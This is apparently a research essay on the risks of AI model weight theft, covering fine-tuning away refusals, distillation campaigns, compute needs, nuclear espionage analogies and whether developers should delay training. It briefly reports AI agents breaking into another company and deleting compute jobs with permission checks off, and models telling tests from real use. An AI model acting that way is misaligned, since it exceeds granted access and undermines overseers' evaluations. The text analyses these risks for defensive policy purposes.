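Anyone can pay to use most frontier models, and criminals already do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers, spies and fraudsters who used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, hackers stole a key to another organisation's AI account and used it for about three weeks to carry out more attacks. Because their requests passed through Anthropic's servers, the company could notice the hackers and cut them off, which it could not have done if they had been running a stolen copy of the model.

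As Nevo pointed out, a thief can also train away the model's refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several studies of this and concludes that the safety behaviour developers add after pre-training is shallow, and that anyone with the weights can reverse it using few resources. Even harmless further training can weaken it.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports similar results for small open-weight models from Google and Alibaba. A very small amount of harmful training sharply reduced how often they refused, and the largest, with 14 billion weights, did no better than the others. Frontier models are far larger, so these tests are only indirect evidence about them. The paper proposes a safer method of further training, which could help an honest company adapt a model without damaging its safeguards, but a thief can choose a different method.

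*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that keeping weights private does not solve this problem, because many developers let customers adapt closed models through a paid training service, and researchers have used such a service to weaken a model's safeguards. This is a fair objection to relying on secrecy alone, but a developer that runs the training can inspect the customer's data, test the adapted model and withdraw it, whereas it can do nothing about a stolen copy.

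### Why someone might steal a model

Banerjee's short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists several possible motives. Some thieves might want to misuse the model without safeguards, for example for mass surveillance or weapons development. Others might sell the weights to a government, which might pay $100 million or more. Some activists might publish the weights because they believe AI should be open to everyone. A country that is behind in AI might want an unreleased model, particularly one that speeds up AI research.

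Running a rival public service is a less convincing motive. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices, because it lacks the chips and would serve fewer customers. A public service could also expose the theft, because a developer can train a model to give an unusual response to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on any service it suspects of running a stolen copy.

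The resale price also depends on the alternatives. A sale for $100 million would bring in ten times the budget RAND assumes for a standard state operation, so theft could be very profitable if someone would pay that much. Banerjee doubts that anyone would, since a buyer who can get a free model only a few months behind would be paying just for that lead. This argument is weaker for a buyer who wants something the free models still cannot do, and it does not apply to a thief who plans to use the model themselves.

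### The computers a thief needs

A thief still needs chips to run the model. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte if each weight is stored in one byte. This is half the storage per weight of the earlier two-terabyte example, and it loses some precision.

An accelerator is a chip designed for AI work. Eight accelerators with 141 gigabytes of memory each, such as Nvidia's H200, have a total of:

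8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

That is enough for one copy of the model, with 128 gigabytes left over for processing requests. The eight chips fit in a single server. At two bytes per weight, the thief would need sixteen chips.

A large data centre gives a rough idea of the cost. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building and power supply. At that rate, eight H200s, which compute at about the same speed as H100s, would cost around $630,000. A crime syndicate with a budget of $1 million could afford the hardware for one copy, or could rent the chips for as long as it needed them.

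One copy of a stolen model can work on many tasks at once. If each copy could run 20 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves), three copies would give a gang of hackers 60 agents working day and night. That could greatly help the gang, but it would be far too little for a large research programme.

The number of copies matters more to a state that wants to automate research or run millions of agents. If eight H100-equivalents run one copy, Huawei's Horinger data centre could run about 10,000 copies, or 200,000 agents at 20 agents per copy. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's computing power. It could therefore run about 2.8 million agents.

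Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. They worked out its power supply from satellite images of its cooling equipment. They based its computing power on estimates of Huawei's chip sales, which narrow it only to between 36,000 and 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even the top of this range is about an eighth of their estimate for Colossus 2.

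Stealing a model does not make an AI data center faster to build. Workers began clearing the land at Horinger in October 2023, the first AI building opened by June 2025, and the site reached its present capacity in August 2026. Epoch AI expects it to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

Comparing single sites understates what a state could do, because copies of a model can run in different places without constant communication. Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 H100-equivalents each, those chips could run about 86,000 copies if China used all of them only for this. The US would still have a large advantage. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

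China may also have larger sites than Horinger. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, relays a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt site that uses only Chinese chips. If all of that power went to chips as efficient as Horinger's, the site would have about 480,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 40% of Colossus 2. The real figure is probably much lower for now, because Z.ai has reportedly switched on only part of the site.

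Export controls on chips therefore limit a state's use of stolen weights mainly when it needs to run a great many copies of the model. They would not stop an intelligence service from using a few hundred copies to plan cyberattacks, and they offer even less protection against a criminal group that needs only one.

The thief also lacks the developer's engineers. A small team can keep a model running, but improving it takes researchers, data and more chips. Unless the thief breaks in again, the stolen model stays as it was on the day of the theft, while the developer keeps improving its own.

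### Imitating the model through distillation

To distil a model, a rival sends it many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Answers that include the model's reasoning are particularly useful because they show how it solved each problem. Developers often use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models.

The US accusation against six Chinese companies, mentioned above, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), released on 8 September, they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They said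 the Chinese government was probably aware of this. They considered distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said it had greatly shortened development and reduced its cost.

The agencies listed the models that most of the companies had used and some of the abilities they had copied. For example, they wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. Stan (2026) notes in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that this figure had helped convince markets that a frontier model could be cheap to build.

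The agencies date DeepSeek's extraction of data for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period, in August and September 2025, and long after R1. DeepSeek could have used those two models for later updates to V3. The list is reasonable evidence that DeepSeek used American models, but it doesn't reliably show how much any of them contributed to R1.

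Anthropic published its own figures the same month, covering much shorter periods. The last column of the table shows each total divided by the number of days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
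| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude. It accused MiniMax of collecting such records by secretly running a service that resold access to American models. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek sometimes passed their own customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers. The companies usually reached Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

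Anthropic made the attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses. But it can see the requests its models receive, and its account broadly matches that of the US agencies, which named four of the five companies in the table.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry said distillation is a common practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms. According to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the specific reports but credited China's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry mostly defended distillation and did not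 address the specific claims about fraudulent accounts. Whether the practice was lawful does not affect how much capability it transferred.

Distillation can be cheap compared with training a model from scratch. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens and cost $10 per million tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $3 million. The company would still have needed its own base model and chips to train it on the exchanges.

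A distilled copy is incomplete, but it can include abilities the rival did not ask about. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. The developer's safeguards do not carry over to the new model. Distillation therefore creates some of the same danger as theft.

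A developer can make distillation harder in ways that would not affect someone who has the weights. Claude now gives users only a summary of its reasoning, and Anthropic tries to detect and block suspicious requests. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

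Distillation also works only on models that a rival can access. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. A rival that stole the weights of such a model would have a model it could not have distilled. It could use the stolen model to train its own, with full access to the stolen model's reasoning and no risk of losing an account. It could also publish the new model without revealing the theft.

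### Stealing the methods behind the model

Algorithmic insights are useful for longer than any single model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe stolen weights as an immediate capability and stolen insights as an advantage that a rival can apply to several generations of its own models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model partly on people's ratings of its answers. A thief who stole this method before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have made every later model more useful.

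Better methods reduce the computing power needed for training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 which found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, insights that put a rival m months ahead of where it would otherwise be reduce the computing power it needs by a factor of:

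2^(m/8)

Insights worth 16 months of progress would let the rival train an equally good model with a quarter of the computing power. To make up for the 14-fold difference between Horinger and Colossus 2, the rival would need insights worth about 30 months. Few insights are likely to be worth that much alone, but a rival that regularly steals new ones could make up a large part of the difference.

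These savings help only those who can train a large model. A criminal group would have little use for a better training method, except to sell it. A state laboratory with thousands of chips and good researchers might prefer the method to the weights, because the weights would give it only one model, which would soon be out of date.

Insights are also easier to steal in some ways, because an important idea may fit into a few sentences that an employee can remember or give away in conversation. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that spying through people was highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

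An insight can stay valuable for anywhere from weeks to years, depending on when others discover it or find something better. Banerjee thinks the weights reveal little beyond the model's architecture, unless the developer has trained the model on internal documents. In that case, a thief might be able to extract secrets by questioning the model. He adds that an attacker who can reach the weights has probably already stolen many of the developer's secrets. A state that breaks into a developer may therefore get both the weights and the secrets.

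### Downloading a free model instead

The easiest alternative to theft is an open-weight model, which is just as free of restrictions. The thief loses only the difference in ability.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this difference in days, using an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he found the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

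| Open-weight model | Days behind when released |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. The best publicly available closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. That lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared.

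The lag is longer for some dangerous abilities. Barry compared models on cybersecurity tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. Claude Mythos Preview had scored 165 in April, and the best closed models in October scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, but they suggest that the blogger who thought GLM-5.3 was as capable as Mythos 5 overrated it, at least in cybersecurity.

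Test scores may also understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in practice. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own staff's work, such as drafting short research articles and designing graphics. Mantell and Stewart write that closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those. This is weak evidence because there were so few tasks and models, but it is a reason not to assume that models with equal test scores would be equally useful to a thief.

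The gap between open-weight models and the leading models shrinks unevenly. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide recent progress into three periods: early growth in model size, then models that reason before answering, and now models that act as agents. In each period, one company moved ahead with an advance and others learned to copy it. They found that open-weight models took half as long to catch up each time. Three periods are too few to establish a trend, and the next advance could open a large gap again. A thief would gain the most from stolen weights just after such an advance.

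### The routes compared

| Route | What the actor gets | How complete it is | How long it takes | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The model itself | Complete, except for the surrounding software and later versions | Hours to weeks to copy, once the thief reaches the file | Anyone with enough chips to run it |
| Fraudulent accounts | The model's answers | Full ability, except where safeguards block it | Almost immediate, but lasts only until the developer closes the account | Anyone who can get past the account checks |
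| Distillation | An imitation of the model | Partial, and best in the areas the questions covered | Weeks or months to collect answers and train on them | A company that can train large models, or anyone if that company publishes the result |
| Theft of insights | Methods for building models | None of the model itself, but useful for several later ones | Months or more to build a new model | A company or state with chips, data and researchers |
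| Open-weight release | Another developer's model | A complete model, about three months behind in general and six to seven in cybersecurity | Hours to download | Anyone with enough chips to run it |

What a thief gains depends on who it is. A criminal group cannot distil a frontier model or use stolen insights, so its alternatives are a fraudulent account and a free model. With stolen weights, it could use the best model instead of a free one, without risking a ban. A rival company can already distil the model, but theft would save it time and provide the abilities its distilled copy lacks. A state with its own developers may gain more from stolen insights in the long run, but only the weights would give it the capability immediately.

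### How stolen weights lose value

Stolen weights lose their value as free models catch up. Someone who had stolen Claude Fable 5 when it appeared, around 9 June 2026, would have had a better model than any free one. By 4 November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a better general model according to Raschka's scores. The thief's advantage would have lasted at most about five months.

A simple model shows how much the starting advantage matters. Suppose free models improve steadily, and that a stolen model's usefulness each month depends on how many months ahead of them it is. If the stolen model is g months ahead at first and the thief takes d months to get it running, the total advantage over its useful life is:

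(g − d)² / 2

With no delay, a model three months ahead gives a total of 4.5, while one six months ahead gives 18. Doubling the lead makes the theft four times as valuable because the thief has a larger advantage and keeps it for longer. With a delay of one month, the totals fall to 2 and 12.5. Slowing a thief down therefore removes a much larger share of the gain when the model's lead is short.

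This calculation works best for commercial uses, where a slightly better model brings slightly more profit. Someone who wants to build a weapon may need only one ability that free models do not yet have, and a few months could be enough to use it. Any damage done in that time remains after free models catch up. Defenders can also no longer count on those months to fix software flaws or prepare in other ways, and the developer may lose some of the time it had planned to spend on safety work.

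The advantage can last much longer if the developer has not released the model. Suppose a thief takes a model six months before its release, and free models match it three months after release. The thief then has nine months with a capability that nobody can buy, distil or download. In the simple formula, with no delay, this gives a total of 40.5, nine times the total for stealing the same model on its release date.

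A thief could use those months to get further ahead. Banerjee gives the example of an unreleased model that makes AI research five times as fast. The gain would be smaller if the thief lacked chips. If the model speeds up only half of the work, and the rest consists of experiments that take as long as before, the whole programme becomes:

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/5) ≈ 1.67 times as fast

If a stolen model made the thief's work two-thirds faster, nine months of work would achieve as much as 15 months without the model. The thief could keep these results after the stolen weights became obsolete.

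When a developer withholds a model because it is dangerous, rivals can't distill it and criminals can't use it through fraudulent accounts. Theft is then one of the few ways to get that capability, and the weights become more valuable to a thief the longer the model stays private.

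## Is the thief less careful than the developer?

Most thieves of model weights would probably be less careful than the developer, although a state might guard a stolen model better than the company that trained it. The harm also depends on where the weights go next, because a thief can lose or sell them. There are no confirmed thefts of frontier models, so the best evidence on how stolen secrets spread comes from nuclear espionage.

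### Three kinds of care

A careful holder of a dangerous model would do three things:

- avoid using the model to harm people, or helping others to do so
- take precautions against accidents and loss of control, such as testing the model and monitoring what it does
- keep the weights from the next thief

An actor can do some of these and neglect the rest. A military laboratory could keep the weights under armed guard and use the model to attack another country's power grid. An academic group might mean no harm and test the model thoroughly but leave the weights on a poorly protected server.

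Theft adds risk of an accident even if the thief is as careful as the developer, because two groups are running the model. Suppose the developer has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident and the thief has an independent 5% chance. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If the thief's chance is 20%, the chance of at least one rises to 24%.

### Why a thief may take fewer precautions

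A thief escapes the legal, commercial and reputational pressures on developers. These pressures matter because few laws require developers to be careful. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that most efforts to manage AI risks remained voluntary. A company that breaks its own framework risks public embarrassment, whereas a thief has made no safety commitments and has already broken the law.

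The thief also knows less about the model's faults. The developer has followed the model through training, tested it and collected reports from users. Developers usually publish some of what they find, but a thief who takes an unreleased model may have only the weights. If the model sometimes deletes data it was told to keep, the thief may not find out until it deletes some of theirs.

A developer that can't solve a safety problem can ask outside researchers, other companies or a government institute for help, but a thief who asks openly reveals the theft. Even inside the thief's organisation, the few people who know where the model came from may be unable to tell the engineers running it.

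### Why some thieves may be careful

A state has good reasons to keep a stolen model to itself. Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to publish stolen weights, because public knowledge of the theft would harm them diplomatically. He adds that developers would tighten their security after a theft, so an attacker might get only one chance, though he suspects there would be more. A state that wants to steal the next model therefore has a reason to hide the first theft by limiting who knows about the model and what they do with it.

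The developer may also be less careful than the argument assumes. Agents run by OpenAI broke into another company, and agents at Anthropic deleted computing jobs while their permission checks were off. A developer's tests can also miss its model's dangerous abilities, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues.

The number of agents an actor runs can matter more than how careful it is. If a developer runs a million agents, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per day of causing a serious accident, the total risk is about 0.1% per day. A thief with chips for only 60 agents, each a hundred times as dangerous because the thief is careless, adds about 0.0006% per day. A thief with so few agents therefore adds little to the risk of accidents, unless a single agent's mistake does much more harm when the thief is running it. Deliberate harm is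 different, because a group planning an attack may need only a few agents.

### Criminals, companies, states and leakers

The table compares four kinds of thief. The entries are judgements about a typical member of each group.

| Thief | Willingness to cause harm | Precautions against accidents | Keeping the weights from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | High, if it pays | Few | Poor, and the group may want to sell them |
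| Rival company | Usually low | Perhaps close to the developer's, but weaker if the company is rushing to catch up | Probably similar to the developer's |
| State | High against its enemies | Anything from strict to very weak | Potentially the best, unless officials sell them |
| Ideological leaker | Usually low | None once the weights are public | None, if the aim is to publish them |

The premise is most convincing for criminals. They already use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, and a stolen model would let them do so without a developer watching. Self-interest restrains them a little, since an extortion gang needs victims who can pay and most gangs would gain nothing from a pandemic. But even these gangs might sell the model to someone willing to use a biological weapon.

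It is harder to judge whether a rival company would be less careful than the developer. It employs people who know how to test a model, and it has customers and a reputation to protect. However, it can't tell regulators or outside testers which model it is running, so they would have to review its safety without knowing this. A company that steals a model has also shown that it will break the law to catch up, which is some evidence that it would skip a slow test for the same reason.

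States differ too much for a single answer. A government could be very careful to prevent accidents in its own laboratories and still use the model to hurt its enemies. Whether that makes it less careful than the developer depends partly on whose safety counts. An ally's intelligence service and a hostile one might take the same precautions with a model, but most people in the developer's country would worry much more about the hostile one.

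An insider may leak the weights out of conscience, because they think the developer is reckless or has no right to keep the model private. Such a person might care more about the public than their employer does, and might know the model's faults better than any outside thief. But however careful they are, they cannot control what recipients do with the weights. Someone who wants to warn the public can usually do so with test results or internal messages, which reveal the danger without passing on the capability.

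### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British atomic bomb project in 1941 and moved in 1943 to the Manhattan Project, the American project that built the first bombs. Codebreakers exposed him as a Soviet spy, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison in March 1950, according to the British government historians' *What's the Context?* (2020).

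Klaus Fuchs was an insider whom the authorities had chosen to trust. *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) reports that he received clearance despite concerns from MI5, the British security service, after the physicist Rudolf Peierls vouched for him. Britain cleared many scientists with communist beliefs whom it would have refused in peacetime, because winning the war came first. MI5 watched Fuchs for several months in 1947 but found nothing, because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. An AI developer in a race has a similar reason to hire quickly and check less.

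Fuchs gave the Soviet Union key information about how the American plutonium bomb worked, including a sketch with its main dimensions, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of the historian David Holloway's book of the same name. Fuchs also revealed how few bombs the US had after the war (only nine in 1946).

His motives seem to have been mixed. History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, a review of a biography by the physicist Frank Close, describes his loyalty to an ideal of communism and his belief that nobody should monopolise the secrets of nature. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) suggests that some of the other atomic spies may have hoped to create a balance of terror. After his arrest, Fuchs told Peierls that atomic knowledge should be shared with the whole world, but he had given it to Stalin's government, which had no intention of sharing it.

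Most estimates of the time he saved the Soviet programme are between six months and two years. In 1950 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission put it at one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, thought the spies had saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today cites a recent estimate of six months to two years. According to Carnegie Quarterly, the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any espionage, which suggests a slightly larger effect for Soviet espionage as a whole.

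The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years after the first American test. If espionage saved the Soviets one or two years, it shortened the American monopoly by a fifth to a third.

The saving was no larger because building a bomb takes more than a design. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway said that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them searching for or mining uranium. It also depended on Soviet physicists who were skilled enough to use the stolen information, and they could have continued without it, though more slowly.

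Secrecy and suspicion limited what the Soviet Union gained from spying. A British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, and nobody acted on it. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the enemy had planted such reports to make the country waste its resources. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet bomb project, could not tell his colleagues about the spies. According to Carnegie Quarterly, he suggested promising ideas at meetings and seminars, and the physicists researched them independently.

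A state laboratory that received stolen weights might fear that the developer had planted a fake or hidden a flaw in the model. It might then test the model more thoroughly than the developer had.

Some of what Fuchs passed on was wrong. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) draws on a declassified history by Hans Bethe, Fuchs's superior at Los Alamos. Within months of President Truman's January 1950 decision to pursue a hydrogen bomb, American scientists found that nearly every important assumption in the design Fuchs knew was mistaken. Bethe thought a Soviet programme based on that design would have failed in the same way. Fuchs had last met his contacts in early 1949, so he could not pass on the correction. A thief with stolen weights would also miss the correction if the developer later found a dangerous fault and fixed only its own copy.

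Discovering the espionage made the US hurry. Hirsch and Mathews write that the Fuchs case influenced Truman's second order, six weeks after his first, for an all-out programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Scientists had not yet done the calculations that later showed the design would fail, although Bethe said they could have done them earlier. So a theft may also make the developer less careful, if the developer rushes to regain its lead.

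Stalin's government kept the secret closely, even from most of its own physicists. His successors helped China's nuclear programme in the late 1950s, but withdrew their experts in 1960 without delivering the sample bomb they had promised. The Soviet Union chose to help an ally in that case, and it never put bomb designs up for sale.

### A. Q. Khan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, went to work for a Dutch engineering firm in 1972. The firm was a subcontractor of the Dutch partner in Urenco, a European group that enriches uranium. Enriching uranium means increasing the share of the type that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. Urenco did this with centrifuges, which separate the types by spinning uranium gas very fast.

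Khan's employers were careless with other people's secrets. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) records that Khan visited the enrichment plant within a week of starting work, with his employers' consent but without clearance. In late 1974 he had 16 days of unsupervised access to advanced German centrifuge designs, which he had been asked to translate. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

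Khan took the designs to use in his own country's programme, and by the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough enriched uranium for a weapon. Pakistan was then moving to a better centrifuge, which left Khan with surplus parts for the old one. He began to export them and reportedly ordered twice as many new parts as Pakistan needed.

| Customer | What Khan's network supplied | How certain it is |
|---|---|---|
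| Iran | Reportedly more than 2,000 centrifuge parts and assemblies by 1995 | Iran has admitted dealing with the network |
| Libya | 20 complete centrifuges, many parts and documents on weapon design | Libya admitted it and gave evidence to inspectors |
| North Korea | Probably old centrifuges, drawings and technical data | Khan admitted the sales, but North Korea denies buying enrichment technology |

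Khan seems to have acted mainly for money, and reportedly received over $100 million from Libya alone. The deal with North Korea may have been a trade, since a physicist quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonproliferation* says Pakistan gave North Korea nuclear technology in exchange for missile technology. Iraq apparently refused an offer in 1990 because it suspected a trap.

Pakistan's government says Khan acted alone, but Laufer notes that military staff from Khan's laboratory travelled with him to North Korea, which suggests the government might have known. The technology spread either because the state chose to spread it or because, despite a strong interest in protecting its nuclear secrets, the state failed to control the man who ran the programme.

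Watching Khan did not stop him either. Dutch intelligence grew suspicious soon after he joined the firm, but American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him, in order to learn more from his activities. Western intelligence services then missed his shift from buying parts to selling them. A developer or government that identifies a thief may face the same choice between acting at once and watching for longer, but a thief could pass on model weights within hours.

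Libya gained little from the designs. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, gives the history. Khan first offered Libya centrifuge technology in 1984, and Libya declined because it lacked the necessary industry and skilled people. It later bought drawings and parts, but did not get a single centrifuge working until 2000. It ordered 10,000 of a better type, but the rotating parts never arrived. Libya gave up the programme in 2003 without having enriched any uranium, and inspectors concluded that it could not have made the parts of a weapon.

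### From the first thief to the last holder

Stolen weights are closer to a finished bomb than to a blueprint. Libya bought bomb designs but lacked the material and factories to use them. A criminal group that bought a model's weights would need chips, but a single server may be enough, so a lack of industry would offer much less protection. The estimates of how much time Fuchs saved the Soviet Union are a poor guide to the effect of stealing weights. His information removed one obstacle among many, whereas a thief with the weights and enough chips has the capability at once.

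But weights go out of date much faster than weapon designs. Khan obtained the blueprints of a bomb that China had tested in 1966, and Libya received what were probably the same plans around 2001, with notes in Chinese in the margins. A bomb design is still dangerous after 35 years, but an AI model even two years old is usually weaker than one that anyone can download. A chain of sales as slow as Khan's would therefore deliver worthless weights.

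Khan's network still resembles a market in stolen weights because much of its information was in computer files. The IAEA warned that this made the information easier to use and spread. Officials found blueprints for at least two types of nuclear weapon on the computers of Swiss businessmen linked to Khan, according to Gulf News' *Report on Libya details robust nuclear trade*. Centrifuges had to travel by ship, and the authorities intercepted a cargo of parts on its way to Libya in October 2003, but nobody can be sure of having found every copy of a file.

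A simple model shows how the number of holders could grow. Suppose each holder passes the weights on to m others, on average, while they are still worth having. If m is below 1, the expected number of holders, including the first thief, is:

1 / (1 − m)

The expected number is 2 if m is 0.5 and 5 if m is 0.8. If m is 1 or more, the expected number keeps growing until the model is out of date or everyone who wants it has it. A state that hides its theft might have an m close to zero. A criminal group that sells copies could easily have an m above 1. A leaker who publishes the file makes the number almost unlimited in one step.

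The loss L from the earlier formula therefore has to include later holders. If s is the chance that the weights pass from the first thief to someone worse, the total is:

L = loss caused by the first thief + s × loss caused by the next holder

In the earlier example, a state caused a loss of 50 and a criminal group a loss of 400. If there is a 10% chance that the state's copy ends up with such a group, the state's L rises from 50 to 90, and nearly half of that expected loss comes from people who could not have broken into the developer themselves.

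Some of these transfers may happen because the first thief no longer values the model. Khan sold old centrifuge parts once Pakistan had better ones. Similarly, a state that steals or builds a newer model has less reason to guard the old one. If the old model is still better than freely available models at a dangerous skill such as hacking, a corrupt official could find buyers for it.

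## Should a developer wait until it can protect the weights?

A developer has good reason to delay training a stronger model if better protection is only weeks or months away and its model would be the best one to steal. A longer wait is harder to justify for a company acting alone, because its rivals would keep working and protection against the most capable states is probably years away.

### A lead that a rival can steal

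American AI companies often justify moving fast by saying the US must stay ahead of China. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that weak security defeats this purpose. The essay considers a superhuman automated researcher, an AI system that does AI research better than people. If a company builds one before it can stop a state's hackers, China may steal it, and the US would then lose the lead it could have used to make the technology safe. Harjas concludes that America should not let its companies develop more advanced AI until they are secure against states.

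The essay first cites Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI, which reached source code but did not test the defences around the weights. The December 2026 ratings, which put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 at best, better support the claim that a state could steal the weights.

An earlier essay, *Lock Down the Labs* from Situational Awareness, gives a similar warning but treats the theft of GPT-4's weights as unimportant. It focuses on the far more powerful systems that companies hope to build later. On this view, a developer needs to wait only before training a model that could decide a contest between states.

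A lead is useful for safety because the developer can stop improving its model for a while and still be ahead when it starts again. A developer with a six-month lead could spend three months testing a model and fixing its faults, and still be three months ahead. But if a rival steals the weights at the start and takes a month to get them running, the lead is only one month. The developer can then cut the safety work to a month, or finish it and risk being up to two months behind.

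Waiting for better security uses up the same lead. The developer stays ahead only if:

wait for security + time for safety work ≤ lead

Suppose that, with today's security, there is a 50% chance that a rival steals the model and spoils the plan, and that better security would cut this to 10%.

| Choice | Chance of finishing three months of safety work while still ahead |
|---|---|
| Train now | 50% |
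| Wait two months for better security | 90% |
| Wait four months for better security | 0% |

The four-month wait leaves only two months of lead, so the safety work no longer fits even if nobody steals anything.

Real leads are about this short. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Reaching SL5 would take much longer, about five years by RAND's 2024 estimate. The talk *Security* describes a task force of around 40 people from across the industry that aimed, in May 2025, to make SL5 possible for American developers within three years.

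A developer with a lead of months cannot wait years without losing it. It can wait weeks or months for improvements such as closing the remaining gaps in SL3, but these mainly stop criminals and insiders. Meeting Harjas's condition, security against states, would probably require a pause so long that it makes sense only if rivals also stop.

Developers can shorten the wait by starting security work while an older model is in use, because work done then reduces their lead only slightly. The newsletter ailabwatch warns against relying on companies' plans to do this, because strong security is expensive, the companies' safety policies explicitly allow them to abandon their plans, and a company that reaches a dangerous level of capability may not have the matching defences ready.

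### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams give up to finish first. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins.

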